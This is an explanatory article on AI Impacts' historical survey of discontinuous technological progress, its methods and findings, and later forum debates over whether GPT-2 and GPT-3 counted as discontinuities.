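# AI Impacts' survey of sudden technological progress and what it implies for GPT-series language models

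## How AI Impacts measured a jump in progress

AI Impacts is a research project that Katja Grace and Paul Christiano founded in 2014 to work on practical questions about the future of artificial intelligence (AI). Between 2015 and 2020, its researchers searched the history of technology, from pyramids to superconductors, for discontinuities. They define a discontinuity as abrupt progress on a metric, such as the longest bridge span, far above what the past trend predicted. They measure its size by how many years earlier the progress arrived than it would have at the old rate.

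The main write-up, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), first appeared in February 2015 and was last substantially updated in April 2020. Its primary authors are Grace, Rick Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Daniel Kokotajlo, though many others helped. In August 2015 the group knew of two good examples, nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors, and AI Impacts (2015) offered a bounty of about $50 to $500 for each further one. The methods diverged as different people took on different cases, and in 2019 the team tried to make them consistent. In a blog post, *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) reported the results, chiefly that ten events had clearly put some trend more than a century ahead.

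AI Impacts studied past jumps because people disagree about whether AI will reach human-level ability in a sudden leap. If it does, it may arrive sooner than forecasters expect, and one company or country is more likely to end up far ahead of everyone else. It would then make more sense to study how to prepare, or how to get some warning, than to work out when the present trend will cross the human level. The frequency of such leaps in past technologies can supply a base rate, a starting estimate that arguments specific to AI can then raise or lower. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the breadth of a human mind), AI Impacts reviewed a number of those arguments and found none convincing, so the estimate rests mostly on the base rate, though AI Impacts called the question open.

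Later writers applied the result to the GPT series, OpenAI's line of language models, which are programs that learn to predict text by training on very large amounts of text. The series includes GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020), and it reached GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, as Keverenge reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

### From suggestions to data

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how the team first collected around ninety suggestions of technological changes that might have been abrupt. The suggestions came from the bounty, questions on Facebook and Quora, and private conversations, and the researchers found a few more by searching Google Images for graphs with a sudden bend. They did not finish investigating around fifty of the suggestions, often for lack of data.

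A suggested case of sudden progress is usually a thing, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin, so someone has to pick a metric whose trend can be measured. For the gin, a machine that takes the seeds out of cotton, possible metrics include the amount of cotton one worker can gin in a day, the cost of ginning a dollar's worth of cotton, the number of injuries to workers and the number of gins in use. A machine could be a huge leap on one of these metrics and unremarkable on another. AI Impacts chose metrics that looked likely to contain a jump and for which it could find data. It left out metrics that would jump for boring reasons, such as the number of live fish in Times Square, and metrics that were nearly the same as one already known to have jumped.

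Each data point is a record, meaning the best value anyone is known to have reached by that date. Where a source gave a range, the researchers generally took the low end, and where they knew only that an improvement came between 2010 and 2015, they dated it to 2015. Both choices make a given record look slightly less impressive. Taking the low end can also make the next record look more impressive, because the improvement is measured from a lower base, and the team planned to note cases where this mattered.

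### The calculation

For each record, a researcher decided what the trend up to that point looked like, nearly always choosing between a linear trend, which adds the same amount every year, and an exponential one, which grows by the same percentage every year. AI Impacts did not search for curves that fit better. The researchers tended to call a trend linear if the data did not bend upward, and leaned towards exponential in doubtful cases.

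The size of the discontinuity, D, then follows by simple arithmetic. For a linear trend,

$$D = \frac{\text{new value} - \text{last value}}{\text{past yearly rate}} - \text{years elapsed}$$

The fraction converts the new progress into years at the old rate, and the subtraction removes the years that really did pass since the last record. For an exponential trend the same formula works on logarithms, because a quantity that grows by a fixed percentage has a logarithm that grows by a fixed amount:

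$$D = \frac{\ln(\text{new value}) - \ln(\text{last value})}{\text{past yearly rate of growth in the logarithm}} - \text{years elapsed}$$

AI Impacts' own example assumes linear growth. A metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new development takes it to 800. That 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. If the metric had instead been growing exponentially by a third of a percent a year (also two units a year at a level of 600), the discontinuity would be about 81 years, because exponential growth would have reached 800 sooner.

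For a rising metric with the same starting and last values, the exponential formula never gives a larger discontinuity than the linear one. AI Impacts' tendency to favour exponential in doubtful cases therefore makes it less likely to find jumps, which is the safer error for a team that was looking for them.

AI Impacts ignored discontinuities of less than 10 years. It called those of 10 to 100 years moderate and those of at least 100 years large. The 95-year example is therefore moderate, but close to the cutoff for large.

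Size alone can mislead, because when a trend is short, noisy or full of gaps, the next point will often land far from any line drawn through the earlier ones. A researcher therefore also judged whether each discontinuity clearly departed from a well-established trend, and AI Impacts called those that did robust. Grace made the judgements in the final list. A very bright flash from argon gas in 1943 put the record for artificial light intensity about 1,000 years ahead of trend, but Grace judged it not robust because there was so little trend to depart from. The 1956 airspeed record of the Fairey Delta 2, a British jet, was only 19 years ahead, but Grace judged it robust because it broke with a long and orderly series.

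This step follows no formula, and another researcher could draw the line elsewhere. Grace expected that more checking might change the list of robust large events by one or two, and would have been surprised to see it gain or lose more than three. Three is a sizable change to a list of ten, but such events would still be rare.

### Rules that decide close cases

Several smaller rules settle whether a famous invention shows up as a jump at all.

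AI Impacts calculated the past rate as the average between the first and last records in the stretch of history that the researcher selected, rather than as the slope of a line fitted to all the points. It argued that this average is a reasonable stand-in because the researcher has already picked a stretch of fairly steady progress. That seems right, but the result depends heavily on where the stretch begins. For example, if a metric is flat from 1900 to 1967 and climbs steeply afterwards, AI Impacts might measure the rate from 1967 to judge a record from 1992. Someone who measured it from 1900 would spread the same gain over about 92 years instead of 25, get a rate almost four times lower, and find almost four times as many years of progress in the new record.

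A record also needs at least two earlier ones, since one point doesn't make a trend. The researchers excluded records when they suspected that earlier data were missing. For example, two obscure improvements to the cotton gin, in 1747 and 1788, each look like a leap of more than a thousand years in cotton ginned per worker, far bigger than Whitney's, but AI Impacts thought that these leaps could easily reflect its own ignorance of earlier gins.

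A sudden gain does not count if it only returns a metric to its old trend after stagnation, because D measures how far ahead of that trend a new point lands. Suppose a metric rises by two units a year, then sets no new record for a century, and then gains 200 units in a day. The jump would shock people at the time, but D is zero, because the formula subtracts the 100 years elapsed from 100 years of progress at the old rate.

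After a single jump, AI Impacts did not assume that progress would continue at the new speed. It generally started a new trend only at the third point, after two fast steps in a row. The second step was therefore still compared with the old, slower trend, so one burst of progress could produce two discontinuities. This happened with the Egyptian pyramids. The Pyramid of Djoser, from about 2650 BC, raised the height of the tallest structure by thousands of years of progress at the earlier rate. The Meidum Pyramid followed some forty years later and added more than a thousand years of progress. Grace counted the first discontinuity as robust but not the second, because it was unclear what trend to expect after Djoser.

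AI Impacts' last rule was to treat a metric's first rise from zero separately, because every metric that starts at zero and ever rises must have one. The past rate is zero at that point, so dividing by it gives a jump of infinitely many years. For example, the number of Xootr kick scooters in the world made such a jump on the first day of production.

This exclusion is more of a concern for AI than for scooters, because a new kind of AI system might do something well from the start that no earlier machine could do at all. AI Impacts called this possibility "starting high" and thought it unlikely to matter. It argued that an important new ability should also show up in some broader metric with a longer history. For example, an AI with a trait valuable enough to transform the economy would also cause a jump in the ability to turn resources into profit, which people have been improving for centuries.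 This argument is persuasive for abilities with large and immediate economic effects, but weaker for those whose effects take years to spread, because the broader metric may rise only gradually. AI Impacts also acknowledged that it might not have looked properly at very broad metrics.

### How much the assumed curve matters

The SS Great Eastern, a British passenger ship of 1858, shows how much the measured size of a jump can depend on the researcher's choice of curve. It was about six times larger by volume than any other ship afloat. *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) used the Royal Navy's largest warships as a proxy because AI Impacts had no long series for the world's largest ships. The world's largest ship can never be smaller than the navy's largest, and three years before the Great Eastern it was only about 4% bigger, so the overall trend can't have been much steeper than the naval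 one.

The record for ship tonnage (an old measure of cargo capacity) rose from 1,522 tons in 1637 to 3,853 tons in 1855. On an exponential trend, the logarithm of tonnage grew by 0.00426 a year over that period. Three years later, the Great Eastern set a record of 22,990 tons, which raised the logarithm by 1.786, or 419 years of growth at the earlier rate. Subtracting the three years that had passed gives a discontinuity of 416 years.

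But the naval data bend upward more sharply than an exponential. They sit closer to a hyperbola, a curve that gets steeper and steeper until it reaches infinity at a definite date. What changes steadily on this curve is one divided by the cube of the tonnage, which was falling towards zero and would have got there in about 1869. The same three ships give very different answers under each assumption:

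| Assumed past trend | What changes by a fixed amount each year | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | tonnage | about 1,790 years |
| Exponential | logarithm of tonnage | 416 years |
| Hyperbolic | 1 / tonnage³ | 11 years |

AI Impacts got nearly the same results when it measured the ships by weight instead of tonnage, with a jump equal to about 400 years of progress on the exponential trend and 13 years on the hyperbolic one.

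On the hyperbola, ships of any size were due by 1869, so a ship that sailed in 1858 could be at most 11 years early. The 11-year figure therefore doesn't show that the Great Eastern was nearly on schedule. The curve also failed as a forecast, since on many measures nobody built a bigger ship for about forty years. But it does describe the earlier history better than an exponential trend. The navy's tonnage record from 1637 to 1876 contains eleven moderate discontinuities measured against an exponential and none measured against the hyperbola.

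AI Impacts kept the exponential figure, in line with its general rule and its view that exponential growth is much more common in technology, so the Great Eastern is on the list of ten. The choice is defensible, but a different default would have taken the ship off the list.

### Why the frequency is a loose upper bound

AI Impacts favoured metrics on which a jump seemed likely, and its bounty paid more for larger and sharper examples. It acknowledged that this skews the collection heavily towards large discontinuities. It wanted to learn how easy they are to find and where they tend to arise. Estimating their frequency would have required sampling from a well-defined population of metrics, and good historical data are too scarce for that.

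AI Impacts' sample was skewed toward trends that people suspected of having jumped. Trends that nobody suspected should jump less often, so AI Impacts offered its frequencies as a "loose upper bound" for similar technological trends. But the researchers followed some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps outside that period. The bound is therefore firmer for the periods they examined than for the whole life of a technology.

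## What the survey found and how rare large jumps are

AI Impacts investigated 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology and found 88 discontinuities of at least ten years. Of these, 39 were large and 20 were robust, but only 14 were both.

One event can cause discontinuities in several trends at once. The Pyramid of Djoser, for example, broke three overlapping records for structure height. The 88 discontinuities came from 63 events, and the 14 large robust ones came from 10. Grace prefers to count events, since anyone can define as many near-identical trends as they like.

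| Event | Year | Metric | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | structure height | over 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern | 1858 | ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | speed of a 140-character message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | speed of a 140-character message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
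| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | speed of passengers and of weapons across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | longest bridge span | over 100 |
| First nuclear weapons | 1945 | explosive power per weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | speed of weapons across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 1987 | highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

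Another five events caused moderate robust discontinuities: the warship HMS Warrior, the Eiffel Tower, the Fairey Delta 2, some pellets shot into space in 1957, and the Burj Khalifa. The other 48 events produced only discontinuities that Grace judged not robust.

Some of the ten are narrower achievements than they look. The 1858 telegraph cable worked for about a month and took 16 hours to carry a 98-word message. Anything over about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship, so the jump may not hold for long messages. The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris from 75 miles away, could send a shell about 25 miles up, when the previous known record was about one mile. But it was inaccurate and carried a small payload, and its main purpose was to frighten Parisians. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone had a reason to build it. In that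 case, the record jumped because demand changed, without a jump in technical ability.

### How the jumps came about

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a jump. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives went from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to about twice as powerful. In 1945, the Fat Man bomb was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. According to AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, this jump equaled around 7,000 years of earlier progress on an exponential trend, and over 3,000 years on a linear trend or on an exponential that ignores early gunpowder. The choice of curve matters much less here than it did for the Great Eastern.

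The jump in explosive power probably came from the gap between chemical and nuclear energy. Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, noted that materials typically store about a hundred thousand times more nuclear energy than chemical energy for the same weight. Even the weakest nuclear source holds about a thousand times more than the strongest chemical one, so engineers had no intermediate explosives to develop. AI Impacts thought this gap explained the jump more directly than the chain reaction, which needs a critical mass of material to start and is often given as the reason. Physicists had also discovered fission only recently. By the time they understood that a bomb was possible, it was already worth an enormous effort, and the Manhattan Project cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars.

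Nuclear weapons did not clearly make explosions cheaper, though. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost roughly $10,000 a ton in 1920. An early atomic bomb cost about $17,000 per ton of TNT it could replace, or $111,000 if the cost of the whole project is spread over the first nine bombs. The comparison is rough, partly because the TNT figure leaves out the rest of the bomb.

AI Impacts has a theoretical explanation for this. If an improvement promises an unusually large gain, people will keep spending on it until the cost offsets much of the gain. The buyer then gets something far better but also far more expensive, so performance jumps without a similar jump in value for money. This would make a jump in AI more likely on a technical measure than in economic value. The argument is plausible, but AI Impacts cites only nuclear weapons to support it, and the cost data for that case are weak.

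The first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919, caused a sudden jump in the speed record for crossing the Atlantic without any discontinuity in nature. Aeroplanes had been getting steadily faster and flying further since 1903, but for years none could cross the roughly 1,600 miles of ocean without stopping, so passenger liners held the record. The Wright brothers' first plane had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour. If it could have crossed the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships' rate of progress. By the time a plane had the range, sixteen years of gradual improvement had made planes much faster, and John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed at around four times the speed of the best liner.

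With missiles, the link between range and speed is a matter of physics. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it travels like a thrown stone. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, the furthest it can go is

$$R = \frac{v^2}{g}$$

where $v$ is its launch speed and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. To cover 1,600 miles it must leave the ground at about 5,000 metres a second, which gives it a horizontal speed of about 7,000 knots. The first successful one, the Soviet R-7, probably averaged around 10,000 knots, and missiles like it cut the fastest delivery from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* also includes a check on the uncertain speed. For the jump to be smaller than a century, the missile would have had to travel at less than 2,314 knots, and at that speed it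 would have come down within 300 kilometres.

There would still have been no jump if planes had improved as fast as rockets. But rockets were improving faster, and they could not compete with planes until they were already far ahead. Grace points out that someone watching both trends could have predicted the jump. That is encouraging for anyone who wants warning of sudden progress in AI, provided they know which threshold to watch. She leaves open how common this pattern is.

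### Inventions that only seemed sudden

Many famous inventions were not discontinuities on the metrics AI Impacts checked. Penicillin, for example, caused no jump equal to ten years of progress in either syphilis deaths or cases in the United States, according to AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* (2020). The largest departure from the trend in deaths equaled about five years of progress and came around 1940, two years before there was enough American penicillin to treat ten people.

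Among syphilis patients who completed their treatment, penicillin may not have cured a larger share than the older treatment with arsenic and bismuth, for which doctors reported cure rates above 90%. But the older treatment took about a year and could be seriously toxic, and perhaps only a quarter of patients received a full dose. Penicillin took about eight days. This was a huge improvement, but so was the arsenic drug Salvarsan in 1910, which replaced a mercury treatment that killed many patients. AI Impacts had no good figures for the overall burden of treatment, so it could only guess that penicillin was not a large discontinuity on that measure.

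Eli Whitney's cotton gin was probably 10 to 25 years ahead of its trend, but Grace did not judge the jump robust, and American cotton production was already rising just as fast before the gin. Even when a survey finds no robust jump for an invention, it is hard to rule out one in some nearby metric that nobody examined, as Grace told podcast host Daniel Filan in *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* (2021).

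The only two AI trends in the survey had no jump of ten years either. In 2012, the neural network AlexNet mislabelled 16.4% of the images in the ImageNet competition, when every entry in the previous two years had mislabelled at least 25%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts it three years ahead of trend on the raw error rate, four on the logarithm of the error rate and six on one divided by the error rate. But two earlier years of results are hardly enough to establish a trend.

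AlexNet also shows that a jump measured in years can be small when the field is moving fast. It eliminated about a third of the errors in a single year, which is a lot by most standards, but earlier entries had also been improving quickly, so the gain was worth only a few years of progress at the earlier rate.

The chess data are much better. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* tracks the rating of the best program on a Swedish list from 1984 to 2018. The largest jump, in 2008, equalled four years of progress at the previous rate. Part of that jump seems to have occurred because the list's organisers moved some programs to a faster computer at about the time a much stronger program took the lead.

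The survey found no large robust discontinuity in image recognition or chess, but this is very weak evidence that AI progress is unusually smooth. Grace commented on these trends that "two isn't very many". If AI trends were exactly like the rest of the survey, two independent ones would both lack such a discontinuity nearly half the time.

### Why "rare" depends on the denominator

AI Impacts calculated the frequency of large robust discontinuities in several ways, and the answers range from a tenth of a percent to almost a third.

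| What is counted | All trends | Trends with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Trends with a large robust discontinuity | 32% | n/a |
| New data points that were one, on average | 1.4% | 4.9% |
| Large robust discontinuities per year, on average | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Share of total progress that came from them, on average | 14% | 38% |

The first figure is much higher than the yearly one because a trend has many years in which to jump, and a single jump is enough to count. The yearly figure depends on the method. AI Impacts calculated a rate for each trend and averaged the rates. Pooling all the years instead lowers the figure to about 0.02%, but that puts a lot of weight on trends that start with thousands of poorly recorded years.

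Large jumps account for a much larger share of progress than of data points because a single jump adds so much progress. In explosives, for example, the step from 2 to 4,500 times the power of TNT accounts for nearly all the progress in the series.

Each figure suits a different forecast. The 1.4% is the best comparison for the chance that the next record on some AI metric will be a large robust jump. The 32% is a closer match for the chance that the metric will ever have such a jump, though that depends on how long a history one has in mind. The 14%, which Grace described as the chance that a given level of progress arises in a large robust discontinuity, seems most useful for forecasting a sudden leap to human-level AI. All these figures are probably biased upward by how AI Impacts chose its trends.

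When Filan asked how common discontinuities are, Grace answered, "not never, but it's not that common". She added that a technology is much more likely to have a jump at some point in its history than at a particular level of progress. A jump in AI, for example, could come well before or well after human-level ability. Filan suggested that nobody should expect a jump in a random technology, but that a decent argument could make one believable. Grace thought that was about right.

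AI Impacts once thought large discontinuities were rarer. In a page on artificial general intelligence written before the investigation was complete, it called their base rate "extremely low". It had then verified only around five discontinuities of more than ten years and knew of several other likely ones. In 2020 Grace wrote that discontinuities, especially large ones, were more common than she had previously thought, "though still not that common".

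She gave two reasons for the change. She had assumed that few good examples existed because they were hard to find, but people later suggested better ones, and the team also found jumps where it wasn't especially looking for them. The more systematic method also found many jumps that don't look remarkable on a graph, and she was less sure how much those matter. Even without them, 15 events produced robust discontinuities of at least ten years, about three times the number AI Impacts had verified earlier.

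Although a chance of 0.1% a year could still be called extremely low, 14% of all progress is too large a share to describe that way. AI Impacts may still be right to have rejected the arguments specific to AI, but a higher base rate makes that rejection less reassuring.

### Where the jumps occurred

Grace noticed that discontinuities often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a relatively sharp change in their growth rate at some point, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 jump and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. If the relationship is real, a jump in AI would be a warning of more fast progress, which may matter more than the jump itself.

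Grace called this a quick observation that someone should check before relying on it. AI Impacts' rule for when to start a new trend also creates some of the overlap. A jump doesn't guarantee faster progress afterwards, either. After the burst of pyramid building that began with Djoser, nobody built anything taller than the tallest pyramid for nearly four thousand years.

Jumps were also most common in what AI Impacts called product features, which are qualities of a usable object that are good to have but are not its main purpose, such as the size of a ship. The 16 trends in product features averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends. For large discontinuities, the averages were 2 and 0.3. The six trends that came closer to measuring a product's main purpose, such as the amount of cotton a worker could gin in a day, had no large discontinuities.

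This contrast is probably weaker than it looks. Product features are easier to measure, so researchers are more likely to find jumps in them. People may also be better at spotting these jumps, and so more likely to suggest them for the survey. In addition, four of the 16 trends are overlapping records for the height of structures, and these account for at least 20 of the 73 discontinuities in the group.

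Jumps may also be more likely on metrics that get little attention. AI Impacts saw weak support for this in transatlantic speeds, which rose gradually while passenger liners were competing for an unofficial prize for the fastest crossing, and less smoothly in the age of flight, when fewer people seemed to care about the record. If this is right, a popular AI benchmark should be less likely to jump than an ability that nobody is trying to measure.

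## Applying the result to GPT-2 and GPT-3

The survey covers no language models, and its only AI trends are in image recognition and chess. AI Impacts last substantially updated the case studies on 12 April 2020, and Grace published her report the next day. GPT-2 was over a year old by then, but OpenAI didn't post the GPT-3 paper until 28 May. It did so to "no fanfare and much scoffing", according to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, a retrospective from two years later.

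AI Impacts does not seem to have assessed either model since. The closest it came was Korzekwa's (2023) post *How popular is ChatGPT?*, which checked the common claim that OpenAI's chatbot had gained users at a record pace. He judged its growth an outlier but probably not a record, since the game Pokémon GO had grown faster. A chatbot can gain users quickly without a jump in the underlying model's abilities, so we can't conclude much about the GPT series from this.

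Other people therefore applied the survey to GPT-3 themselves, mostly in online forum discussions. Their numbers are rougher than AI Impacts' own.

### A wider sample of technologies

AI Impacts found a large robust discontinuity in 32% of its trends, but it had looked for trends that jumped. In 2020 the forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to estimate a base rate without this selection problem. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors were presumably not thinking about jumps. He read about each one, mostly in its Wikipedia entry, and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have one and 18 probably did not. He called 12 of the jumps "big", which is 24% of the list.

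Sempere's standard for a big jump was looser than AI Impacts' standard for a large robust discontinuity, because he did not require data or a calculation. He assumed that about a third of his 12 big jumps would pass AI Impacts' tests, which gives 4 out of 50, or 8%, and he rounded this to about 10%. He also suspected that the tests were too strict. For example, AI Impacts had not counted the fall in book prices after the printing press as a large robust discontinuity, because the earlier price trend was too unclear.

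Sempere then estimated how long a technology takes to jump. The average wait from a technology's first mention to a big jump was 1,055 years, but a few technologies with very long histories, such as printing and aluminium, raise that average. When he left out printing and counted from 1750, or from the technology's beginning if that was later, the average wait fell to 88 years, or a chance of roughly 1% a year. This rate applies only to technologies that jump at some point. For an arbitrary technology, with a 10% chance of ever jumping, the chance is about 0.1% a year.

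For AI he raised the estimate from 10% to about 30%, with a chance of perhaps 2% a year if a jump is coming. The product is about 0.6% a year, six times his figure for an arbitrary technology. He said he raised the estimate because he knew more about AI than about a random technology, "perhaps because GPT-3 was maybe a discontinuity for language models". He also said that he had not done this in a principled way and that more thought might change the number substantially. The 10% comes from a count, but the increase to 30% is a hunch, and GPT-3 is the only evidence he named for it.

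A researcher from AI Impacts commented that the two percentages describe different stages of a search. The 32% is the share of promising cases that had a large robust discontinuity, while Sempere's 24% is roughly the share of all technologies that would look promising. Multiplying the two makes sense and gives about 8%.

The two lists also had eight technologies in common. Sempere had marked seven of these as plausible big jumps, and AI Impacts had found large robust discontinuities in three of those seven, a little over 40%. That would push his estimate up slightly. Sempere replied that eight cases are too few to tell. If the true rate were 32%, three discontinuities out of eight would be about as likely as two.

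The researcher's other concern was that Sempere's entries varied enormously in breadth, from robotics, which contains many technologies, to condoms, which are more or less one. Even if jumps are very rare, a broad field will probably contain one somewhere, so counting fields overstates the rate for a single technology. AI may be better treated as a broad field, but then many of its jumps won't matter for safety. For example, the researcher thought a sudden improvement in diagnosing cancer would be much less worrying than one in predicting geopolitics. Sempere went back to his data and found big jumps in 24% of the broad categories and 24% of the narrower ones. Medium jumps were more common in the broad categories (29% against 10%), and small ones in the narrower categories (28% against 14%). The concern is reasonable in principle, but his small sample gives little evidence that big jumps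 are more common in broad categories.

### Whether a jump in spending counts

One commenter immediately objected to the remark about GPT-3, describing the model as an almost perfect example of continuous progress. OpenAI had noticed that language models follow a scaling law, a regular relation between a model's prediction error and its size, data and computing power. It then built a much larger model to see whether the relation would hold, and it did.

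Someone else replied that the scaling law was irrelevant, and by AI Impacts' definition this is right, because the formula compares records with dates. A scaling law relates prediction error to computing power and contains no dates. If a company suddenly used ten years' worth of growth in computing power on one model, the result could fit the scaling law exactly and still arrive ten years early.

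The sceptic accepted that the case was incomplete, but argued that any such jump would come from a jump in spending, which is easier to foresee than a new invention. The example was a hypothetical secret American project that had been running for five years on the scale of the Manhattan Project. It might cost $1 trillion, 10,000 times as much as the largest AI projects of the time, which cost about $100 million. But the computing power used in the largest training runs had been growing so fast that a 10,000-fold increase equalled slightly less than four years of progress, so even this project would fall short of AI Impacts' ten-year minimum.

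The conclusion depends heavily on the growth rate. A factor of 10,000 in four years means tenfold growth every year, which no budget can sustain for long. If spending were growing by half each year instead, the same secret project would be about 23 years ahead. A slower trend would make a ten-year jump easier to produce, even though the project would be no more impressive.

Another participant recalled that several of the discontinuities in the survey had come from sudden investment. The atomic bomb is the obvious candidate, although it also needed a new source of energy. The sceptic did not dispute this, but wanted to treat the two causes separately. If many historical jumps came from sudden spending, and sudden spending on AI is unlikely, then the historical base rate is too high for AI. That inference is fair, but it depends on the forecast about spending being right. The participant thought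 that a report on the future of AI by the researcher Ajeya Cotra had mostly assumed that investment would not jump, and did not remember it examining whether any major actor might be running a secret project.

The same participant's stronger objection was that perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) is only one thing to look at. A jump on any "strategically significant" dimension, such as reasoning, common sense or writing code, would matter. GPT-3 could be unremarkable on perplexity and still be a leap in one of these.

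The chance of a large robust discontinuity depends on how many metrics are considered. In the survey, an average of 1.4% of new records were discontinuities of this kind. If a new model set records on ten important metrics, and each record had an independent 1.4% chance of being one, the chance of at least one would be about 13%. Real metrics are correlated, since a model that reasons better will probably also code better, so the true chance would be lower than 13%, but still higher than for a single metric chosen in advance.

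The two sides still agreed about GPT-3 itself. The participant who wanted to count every important dimension thought it probably wasn't a discontinuity on any of them, because it continued the trends that earlier GPT models had set, including the one in spending. The idea's main remaining defender said that OpenAI had built a much larger model sooner than expected, and that its output had crossed a personal threshold for "scarily good".

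### Using the survey to argue for faster progress

In a separate discussion, one commenter drew the opposite lesson from the same survey, citing Grace's observation that jumps often come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. GPT-3 and AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had both arrived earlier than people expected. The commenter concluded that they were discontinuities and that AI had probably entered a period of faster progress.

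The weak step is inferring a discontinuity from surprise. AI Impacts measured jumps against the past trend, not against what people expected, and the two can differ when few people are watching the trend. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had generally anticipated a large increase in the size of AI models in early 2020. Progress may well have sped up around this time, but the survey doesn't support inferring this from GPT-3 until someone shows that GPT-3 was a jump from the past trend.

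The survey is also cited as evidence for gradual progress. In Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander summarises a debate between Christiano, who expects AI to transform the economy fairly gradually, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a sudden leap. Alexander credits Grace with "lots of great examples" of technologies that improved smoothly. She did find many, but she was looking for technologies that improved suddenly.

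### GPT-3 on Penn Treebank

The most direct attempt to measure GPT-3 against a past trend uses perplexity. A language model reads a text one word at a time (or one fragment of a word) and assigns a probability to each possible next word. If $p_i$ is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next, then over a text of $N$ words

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

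A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in twenty would have a perplexity of 20, the same as if it were picking at random from twenty equally likely words. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

In 2021 Matthew Barnett posted a chart of the best perplexity results over time on Penn Treebank, a collection of English text long used to compare language models. Lower perplexity is better, and GPT-3, the last point, fell visibly below the trend line. Barnett called this a discontinuity, though "not a very shocking one", because ordinary progress would have reached the same level in about one or two years. He chose Penn Treebank because it had plenty of data, and said that other tasks looked basically the same.

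AI Impacts would have ignored a lead of one or two years, which is smaller than AlexNet's. Barnett's figure is approximate because he read it off a chart and did not apply AI Impacts' formula, but the true lead would have to be at least five times his estimate to reach ten years.

His explanation was also financial. OpenAI may have seen an opportunity to spend far more on computing power for a language model than anyone else, and so got about two years ahead. The writer Gwern objected that perplexity on Penn Treebank had nothing to do with why GPT-3 mattered. But Barnett had claimed only that someone extrapolating the trend in 2018 could have predicted roughly this score at roughly this time.

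### Why ten years is such a high bar

Parameter counts help show how AI Impacts' measure works here. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and their count roughly measures the model's size. The following calculation is only an illustration, because size is something developers pay for rather than an ability, and three models make a very short trend.

| Model | Developer | Date | Parameters |
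|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | 1.5 billion |
| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | February 2020 | 17 billion |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion |

From GPT-2 to Turing-NLG, the record grew by a factor of about 11.3 in one year, so its logarithm rose by 2.43. GPT-3 then raised the logarithm by another 2.33 in a little over three months. On an exponential trend,

$$D = \frac{\ln(175) - \ln(17)}{2.43} - 0.29 \approx 0.7 \text{ years}$$

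A model ten times larger than any earlier model was only about eight months early. To be ten years early, it would have needed roughly $10^{21}$ parameters, about seven billion times as many as GPT-3 has.

With a linear trend, GPT-3 would instead be 9.9 years ahead and only just miss the threshold, because the record had risen by 15.5 billion parameters in a year and GPT-3 added 158 billion. But the earlier history does not look linear. BERT, a Google model from 2018, had 340 million parameters, so the record was already growing by increasing amounts. AI Impacts would almost certainly have chosen the exponential trend.

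The improvement needed for a ten-year jump rises steeply with the speed of the trend. It is about 22% on a metric that improves by 2% a year, but a factor of about 35 billion on one that grows 11.3-fold a year. Hardly any single AI system could achieve that, however much it changed what people can do with a computer.

GPT-3 was therefore not a discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition, but this is not very informative, because the same would be true of almost any model. It is also little comfort to someone who wants time to prepare. If the field moves quickly enough, a jump worth two years of progress could leave a government without a plan when it needs one immediately.

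### An earlier break

If GPT-3 mostly continued a trend, the sudden change may have come when that trend began. Even the sceptic about GPT-3 accepted that spending on language models could have jumped in 2018 or 2019, but doubted that it had.

In the unfinished draft *larger language models may disappoint you*, the blogger nostalgebraist (nost, 2021) argued that the break came earlier. On this view, the new models were a huge advance over their predecessors, but most of the advance came with the smallest of them, BERT-Base and the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Making them larger mainly made their existing abilities more reliable. When nostalgebraist ran a chatbot on successively larger models, each increase in size was barely noticeable, but several together made a clear difference.

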